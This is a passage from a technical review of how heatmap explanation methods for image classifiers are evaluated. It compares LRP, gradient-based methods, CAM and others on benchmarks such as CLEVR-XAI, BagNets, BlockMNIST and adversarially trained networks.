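In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) used the outside-inside ratio to study how much classifiers rely on context. They applied LRP to a deep network and to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local image features before classifying the image. They tested both on images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes.

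For the deep network, the ratio ranged from 0.09 for aeroplanes to 0.68 for chairs. If the bounding box fills a quarter of the picture, about 79% of the relevance falls inside the box for aeroplanes and 33% for chairs, compared with 25% for a uniform heatmap. For boats, the ratio was 0.28 for the deep network and 1.08 for the Fisher vector classifier, whose heatmaps showed most of the relevance on the water. A high ratio may therefore accurately reflect a classifier's reliance on context.

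The ratio measures heatmap mass, adjusted for the size of the box, and can improve even when the heatmap covers less of the object. On ImageNet, GoogleNet used less context by this measure than two shallower networks, and its heatmaps were also much sparser. The study did not test gradient saliency, so it can't show which backward rule produces heatmaps that cover more of the object.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, compared several LRP rules by the share of positive relevance inside the bounding box, again a measure of mass. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. To check that the boxes were a sensible reference, they covered either the object or its surroundings with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score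 more.

In the table, "small" means the box fills at most a quarter of the picture. The last row is one version of composite LRP, which uses different rules in different layers.

| Method | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform heatmap | 54.7% | 12.8% | 32.2% | 10.0% |
| LRP-0, equal to gradient × input | 63.2% | 23.6% | 48.0% | 23.6% |
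| Guided backpropagation | 71.0% | 31.2% | 47.0% | 21.2% |
| z+ rule | 69.9% | 30.6% | 40.3% | 16.3% |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 | 70.6% | 33.2% | 45.2% | 20.5% |
| Composite LRP, α = 2 | 71.4% | 39.7% | 53.2% | 30.7% |

The uniform heatmap does well on ImageNet because the average bounding box fills more than half the picture. Small objects distinguish the methods better, and composite LRP has a clear lead on them in both data sets.

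The other rankings depend on the data set. LRP-0, which keeps the gradient's mask, did worse than the z+ rule on ImageNet but better on PASCAL VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's weak ImageNet result to the greater depth of VGG-16, where gradients are more likely to shatter. They also note that the αβ-rule tends to mark every object in a picture, which lowers its score more on PASCAL VOC, where pictures can contain several classes. The network and the type of picture both changed between the tests, so we can't separate their effects.

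### Exact object masks in CLEVR-XAI

A bounding box also contains background, so in 2020 Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark with exact object masks. It consists of 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good heatmap should highlight that sphere. The simpler part of the benchmark has 39,761 questions, each about a single object, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly.

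Arras and colleagues measured both mass and rank accuracy, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters. "Large" objects here have more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass, all objects | Rank accuracy, all objects | Mass, large objects | Rank accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule with a special input rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| LRP, z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
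| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For large objects, the gradient heatmap has more of its mass on the target than guided backpropagation does (0.82 vs. 0.76), but its rank accuracy is lower (0.55 vs. 0.63). The gradient's strongest values fall mostly on the object, but many of the object's other pixels rank below parts of the background.

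Part of the difference between the columns comes from how Arras and colleagues combined the colour channels. They chose the procedure that gave each method its best score, and for mass this usually meant squaring the values. If one pixel on the object has a value of 2 and one outside it has a value of 1, the object has 67% of the total before squaring and 80% afterwards. Squaring gives more weight to the pixels with the highest values, which makes mass even less informative about coverage.

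Among these tests, LRP's rank accuracy of 0.72, against 0.34 for the gradient, supports the 2015 prediction most strongly, but that accuracy depends on the propagation rule. LRP performed very poorly when Arras and colleagues used the ε-rule in every layer with ε = 0.001, which nearly preserves the mask. The z+ rule both softens the mask and drops negative contributions, so its success could come from either change.

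Arras and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the benchmark itself. This particularly helped SmoothGrad, which would have lost at least 0.08 in rank accuracy with the settings its developers recommend. Integrated gradients depended heavily on its reference image. A black image gave a rank accuracy of only 0.27, compared with 0.53 for the best choice.

The results don't show whether the z+ rule loses information about the class. Arras and colleagues argue that convergence did not harm the heatmaps in their 12-layer network, because LRP found the object each question was about. But the question also changes which hidden units are active. These activations can lead the heatmap to the right object even if it would look the same for a different answer.

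### A fixed blob in the centre

Researchers in weakly supervised object localisation also need heatmaps that cover whole objects. They train networks with only image labels, such as "duck", and then try to locate the object.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, compared six such methods with a blurred blob in the centre of every image. The blob uses no network at all. For ImageNet and CUB they measured the share of correct boxes, and for OpenImages, which has object masks, they measured pixel average precision. Averaged over three networks, CAM scored as follows:

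| Data set | Measure | Centre blob | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Correct boxes | 52.5% | 63.5% |
| CUB | Correct boxes | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| OpenImages | Pixel average precision | 45.8% | 59.1% |

So a score of around 50% may reflect little more than photographers' habit of placing the subject in the middle.

The other five methods change the training, for example by hiding or mixing parts of images, so that the network responds to more than the most informative detail. The best of them improved on CAM by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Earlier papers had reported much larger gains, partly because they applied a fixed threshold to every heatmap. For a photograph of a duck, CAM's heatmap peaked at the face, while two of the newer methods highlighted more of the body. When Choe and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method, the boxes were about equally good, because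 CAM's heatmap also included the body, with lower scores.

A perfect score may also be impossible for a faithful heatmap. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks whose feet appear in few pictures, while water appears in many. If water is better evidence for "duck" than feet are, a faithful heatmap must rank water above feet, so any threshold that includes the feet also includes the water.

Choe and colleagues initially left gradient methods for future work. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), added tests of four of them on OpenImages. It used the same trained networks for CAM and the gradient methods, and applied the same heavy blur to all gradient heatmaps. The measure is a version of pixel average precision, so coverage of the object affects the score.

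| Method | VGG | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 |
| Centre blob | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Gradient saliency scored 7 to 9 points higher than the blob and slightly higher than guided backpropagation in all three networks. The sharp outlines of guided backpropagation therefore did not help here, although the blur would have removed most of their detail. SmoothGrad did worse than the blob on ResNet, so gradual change did not guarantee a fuller heatmap. The comparison does not include LRP.

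### How depth and blurring widen a heatmap

CAM's lead over the gradient methods may come from computing its heatmap at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Suppose that layer has 14 by 14 positions and the picture measures 448 by 448 pixels. Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the picture turns one bright position into a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels, where a gradient heatmap at the pixels could mark a single dot.

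The same problem affects other comparisons. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a localisation error on VGG-16 of 46.4% for its own method and 51.5% for gradient saliency with colour segmentation. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the maps of the last convolutional layer, so the two methods differ in which layer they map as well as in how they use the gradient.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) therefore compared methods at the same layer. They treated everything below a chosen layer as preprocessing and explained only the part of the network above it. They tested the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and several other methods, but not LRP, at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

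Each test picture was a 2 by 2 grid of four photographs. The score is the share of the heatmap's positive part that falls on the correct photograph, so a uniform heatmap scores 25%. Like Focus in the soft-gate experiments, this score doesn't measure how much of the object the heatmap covers.

In an ordinary grid, a photograph of one dog breed may contain evidence for another, so a score on a photograph of another class isn't necessarily an error. Rao and colleagues therefore also built a version in which each photograph has its own classifier output, with no connection to the other three, so any score on another photograph is certainly wrong. They placed a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner to detect methods that highlight every example of a class, whether or not it influenced the output.

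Differences between some methods effectively disappeared when Rao and colleagues compared them at the same layer. Smoothing the heatmaps greatly improved some methods, including integrated gradients, though the benefit depended on the network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found similar trends on 3 by 3 grids.

Blurring the five-pixel heatmap can raise its coverage without telling us anything new about the network. Suppose the object is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, with four of the bright pixels at the centres of its quarters and the fifth near the middle. If we spread each pixel's score evenly over the 5 by 5 pixel square centred on it, the heatmap covers the entire object. Coverage rises from 5% to 100%, while mass stays at 100%.

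LRP's flat rule can have the same effect within the backward pass. It divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of their values or weights. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, relevance from one unit reaches 9 pixels after one layer and 49 after three. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that as they use this rule in more layers, a heatmap for "tiger cat" changes from details such as the fur pattern to a coarse patch over the cat.

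Image segmentation can fill in an object too, as GraphCut did in 2013. *XRAI* (2019) combines integrated gradients with regions of the image. On ImageNet pictures with object masks, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.786, compared with 0.715 for Grad-CAM and at most 0.681 for integrated gradients. XRAI improved on integrated gradients without using a softer mask at the rectifiers.

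### Comparisons that change only one step

Guided backpropagation differs from deconvnet only in using the mask, so according to the 2015 argument, deconvnet should cover more of the object. On CLEVR-XAI, deconvnet's rank accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.53 for guided backpropagation.

These are the best versions of each method, and they apply the modified rule to different layers. But guided backpropagation is also more accurate when both methods apply the rule to the same layers. Its accuracy drops by only about 0.10 when the rule is confined to the convolutional layers, as it was for deconvnet, while deconvnet's accuracy falls to nearly zero when the rule applies to every rectifier.

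The comparison puts deconvnet at an unusual disadvantage because the CLEVR-XAI network has no max pooling, so there are no pooling switches to carry information about the image. In GoogleNet, which has max pooling, deconvnet tied with gradient saliency in the 2016 box test. Removing the mask and adding backward rectification could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out in that tie.

Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation use the same mask, so comparing them isolates the effect of backward rectification. Rectification raised rank accuracy from 0.34 to 0.53 on CLEVR-XAI but made almost no difference on OpenImages. SmoothGrad, which softens the average effect of the mask, did better than the gradient on CLEVR-XAI and worse on OpenImages. The heavy blur on OpenImages and the tuning on CLEVR-XAI may explain some of the disagreement between the two tests.

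None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of the jump in the mask, because deconvnet, the z+ rule and SmoothGrad all change something else too. A direct test would soften only the gates, keep the layer and any blurring the same, and measure the change in rank accuracy or pixel average precision. Satkiewicz and colleagues came close to this test with their soft backward gates, but they did not measure coverage.

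## Whether the classifier itself relies on whole objects

A faithful heatmap should leave out any part of the object that the classifier ignores, so even a direct test of coverage would not show how much coverage is correct. To judge a heatmap method, we need to know what classifiers rely on, or construct cases where we know the answer.

### Classifying photographs from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that can only use small patches. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace many of the 3 by 3 filters. A 1 by 1 filter takes no input from neighbouring positions, so each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The network classifies an image in three steps:

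1. It converts each patch into 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier turns these features into evidence for each class.
3. The class score is the average of this evidence over all patches.

The map of patch evidence therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributes to the score, without any backward pass.

BagNets are surprisingly accurate. With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. The table shows how often the top prediction alone was correct, as reported in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). By that measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.68% in experiments by Hooker and colleagues.

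| Patch width | Share of a 224 by 224 image | Accuracy of the best guess | Correlation with VGG-16's class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% | 0.88 |

A BagNet uses small patches, but it can still cover a whole dog by collecting evidence from every part, one patch at a time. It can't use the way the parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. "Relying on the whole object" can therefore mean using evidence from all its parts or using their arrangement. The 2015 argument about "all the features that compose a given car" is about the parts, and a heatmap with one score per pixel couldn't show their arrangement.

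Some of the most informative patches are not on the object. BagNets often identify a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A faithful heatmap for such a photograph should highlight the angler's fingers.

#### How closely standard networks behave like BagNets

Brendel and Bethge tested whether standard networks also add up evidence from separate patches. They replaced patches spread across an image with their average colour, both one at a time and all together. In a BagNet, the separate changes in the score add up to the combined change if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

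They also scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves local texture but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, so the result can't be extended to them.

In a third experiment, Brendel and Bethge compared heatmaps. They masked each heatmap's 100 highest-ranked patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and measured the remaining probability of the leading class. A lower probability means that the heatmap was better at identifying important patches.

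| Heatmap | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |

The BagNet heatmap did best on all four classifiers, even though it came from a different network and the other heatmaps came from the classifier being tested. LRP with the ε-rule did slightly better than gradient saliency on two classifiers and slightly worse on the other two. The patches that matter to a BagNet evidently matter to standard networks too. A heatmap made from patches may have an advantage in a test that masks patches, but this probably doesn't explain such a large lead over gradient saliency.

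These results suggest that a faithful heatmap for VGG-16 should often show separate details. If gradient saliency doesn't show a whole car on this network, the classifier may be part of the reason.

### Texture, shape and the arrangement of parts

In an influential 2019 study, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely more on texture or shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

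Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They note that the texture also carried colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, making its signal stronger. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of making two compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested the networks and 20 people on 800 images from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the tiles, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of each participant's or network's accuracy on the original images. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on images paired with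 text.

| | Tiles shuffled, 3 by 3 grid | Tiles shuffled, 6 by 6 grid | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on local shape (the form of individual parts), not on texture. Modern training reduces this reliance even when the architecture stays the same.

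The sharp drop with the 6 by 6 grid doesn't mean that ResNet-50 needs the whole object, because a BagNet with 33-pixel patches would also lose most of its normal input. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one tile, compared with about 43% for the 3 by 3 grid. The shuffling also creates artificial edges, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may affect the results.

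Doshi and colleagues tested arrangement more directly. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces are arranged to show different objects. For example, one picture might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A model scores a point only if it recognises both, so local details alone are not enough. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

| Model | Pairs with both objects recognised |
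|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 77.8% |

SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on labels have similar designs and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model can use arrangement. DINOv2's score collapsed when Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in the middle layers to nearby image patches, but it changed little when they allowed attention only to distant patches.

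The test uses computer-generated paintings and measures what a model can do, which may differ from what it does with a typical photograph. Still, faithful heatmaps for SigLIP and ResNet-50 could look very different, even if the same backward rule produced both.

In transformers, it is also harder to predict where the evidence lies. Kim, Han and Kwak note in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) that attention mixes information from distant parts of the image, so the pixels behind a feature may lie far from the feature's own position. In convolutional networks, by contrast, a unit is influenced mostly by an area much smaller than the one it could theoretically use.

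### Tests where the evidence is known

Since we can't be sure what a trained classifier relies on, some researchers design the evidence themselves, but designing the images alone doesn't ensure that the classifier uses all of that evidence. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that ignored the centre would therefore have been correct, but it would have received a lower score on a benchmark based on the design of the pictures.

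Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network has 17 layers and identifies the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. Rectifiers detect each colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a colour adds the same amount to that colour's score, so the correct heatmap for that score marks all those pixels equally.

This network is a counterexample to the 2015 argument. To detect a colour value N, it combines rectifiers into a function that rises from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N, then falls back to 0 at N + 1. Every matching pixel is exactly at the peak, where the masks jump and the slope changes from 1 to −1. Because the slope has the same size on both sides, gradient saliency for the raw score would mark every pixel of the colour in the basic version of the network, so the jumps do not make the heatmap local.

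Zhang and colleagues compared each heatmap with the known evidence using an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated gradients passed when its reference image was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was the usual black. DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

They also checked how well perturbation tests rank heatmap methods. One version of the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, much as a trained classifier might respond to damaged images. The correlation between the test's ranking and the true ranking was lower in this version than in the one without this behaviour. It fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for deleting the highest-scoring pixels, and from 0.42 to 0.02 for inserting pixels into a blank image. These results give another reason to be cautious about LRP's lead in the 2015 perturbation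 test, although hand-built networks may not behave like trained ones.

FunnyBirds (Hesse et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to the parts of an object. Researchers can remove a whole part of an artificial bird, measure how the classifier's output changes, and compare that change with the importance the heatmap assigns to the part. This addresses the 2015 question more directly than an object mask does, because it tests which parts the classifier used. Removing one part at a time can still miss evidence. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the bird, removing just one may not change the output.

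#### Gradients that mark an irrelevant block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a simpler test called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit appears at the top or bottom at random. The trained networks labelled 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed the predicted label.

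A good heatmap should therefore mark only the digit. But in standard networks, the largest derivatives were in both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, the derivatives highlighted the digit and left the other block almost unmarked. They call the original problem feature leakage, meaning that the heatmap for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

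In BlockMNIST, drawing a digit over the square pattern would change the score, much like drawing a motorbike on the empty street in the scooter example. The gradient may describe this sensitivity correctly, but a reader could easily mistake the sensitivity for evidence already in the picture.

Shah and colleagues found the same leakage with LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes. Leakage is therefore not limited to methods that use the gradient's mask, and SmoothGrad's averaging did not remove it.

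The occlusion result also makes the test less conclusive. If covering part of the irrelevant block changes the class score, the network responds to that block even if the label stays the same, so some of the marks outside the digit may be accurate.

### What adversarial training does to the gradient

Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks did much better on BlockMNIST, and their gradients marked only the digit. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters each training image to cause a mistake, and the network learns to give the correct label anyway. This changes only the learned weights. The network still has the same rectifiers, and the gradient rule still multiplies by the same kind of mask.

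Shah and colleagues also studied a simplified problem that shows how this can help. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which determines the class, and the rest are zero. We can write down two networks that classify every input correctly:

- Network A adds up the first five numbers.
- Network B computes max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, −x − 0.5) for each of the first five numbers x, then adds up the results. It therefore ignores any value between −0.5 and 0.5.

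Suppose the third number is 1. Network A's derivative is 1 for all five numbers, so its heatmap marks four positions that contain no evidence. In Network B, the rectifiers at those positions are off, so only the third number has a nonzero derivative.

Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. The attacker lowers the third number to 0.65 and the other four to −0.35. Network A's score becomes 0.65 − 1.4 = −0.75, which gives the wrong class. Network B's score is still positive, at 0.15. Adversarial training therefore favours a network like B.

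Shah and colleagues observed the same pattern in trained networks. The derivatives of standard networks weighted all five positions equally, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted the correct one. Shah and colleagues also proved that a very wide standard network can reach a solution whose derivatives are equal everywhere the evidence might appear.

In Network B, the masks make the heatmap more accurate. If we replace them with the soft backward gates described earlier, with τ = 0.6, the third position gets about 0.80 and each of the other four gets about 0.40. The heatmap now covers more positions, but the added ones contain no evidence. (Multiplying by the input would remove them here because the other numbers are exactly zero. It wouldn't help in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block contains a visible pattern.)

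#### Results on photographs

On ordinary images, Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their derivatives. They trained one new network on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked ones, then compared their accuracy. The highest-ranked pixels were more informative for adversarially trained ResNets, while for standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels were more informative whenever the new networks received less than about 40% of the image.

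The difference was also clear in other convolutional networks. With 20% of the pixels visible, the advantage of the highest-ranked pixels was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points in three standard networks, and about 15 points after adversarial training. The test relies on retraining, so it has the same weaknesses as ROAR.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared standard and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet images. The standard networks' gradients were noisy, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients showed recognisable structures, such as the outline of a goblet. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the rank correlation between the gradients before and after was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the standard networks must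 have been below about 0.03.

These results suggest that the mask alone doesn't explain noisy gradients or missing outlines, because the masks were still in place when the outlines appeared. The mask may still contribute, since adversarial training might make the jumps smaller or less frequent near real images and so reduce their effect on the heatmap. The experiments also didn't measure how much of each object the gradients covered.

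Adversarial training also reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.59% to 56.25%. An adversarially trained network is a different classifier, so its clearer gradient doesn't show what the standard network's gradient should have looked like.

An outline in the gradient does not prove that the classifier uses the object's overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training increased classifiers' preference for shape over texture but did not change their score on the rearranged pictures.

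### Whether a grainy gradient is a fault

Many researchers consider the graininess of ordinary gradient heatmaps a flaw in the explanation. Bansal and colleagues, for example, list noise, saturation and sudden changes at rectifiers among the problems with these heatmaps. Kim and colleagues avoid gradients in most of the network for a similar reason. Their method traces how much each feature contributes to the next layer during the forward pass, and they report that it is robust to noise and manipulation.

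Mehrpanah and colleagues took the opposite view, arguing from their frequency measurements that the grain describes the classifier accurately. Adversarial training gives this view some support, since it changed the grain by changing only the weights. Shah and colleagues add that any accurate explanation of an unstable network must also be unstable. Stability alone doesn't make a heatmap useful, since one that never changes would be perfectly stable.

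Smoothed heatmaps can make two classifiers appear to use more similar evidence than they do. Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the standard ResNet-50 and compared the result with the plain gradient of the adversarially trained version. The similarity rose to as much as 1.4 times its original value as they averaged over a larger number of noisy copies of each image. Guided backpropagation raised it from 0.239 to 0.377.

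But both networks classified all of these images correctly, so some of the similarity could come from evidence they share. Smoothing might reveal that evidence, or it might only bring out the same object outline in both. To find out, we would need to know which parts of each image each network used.
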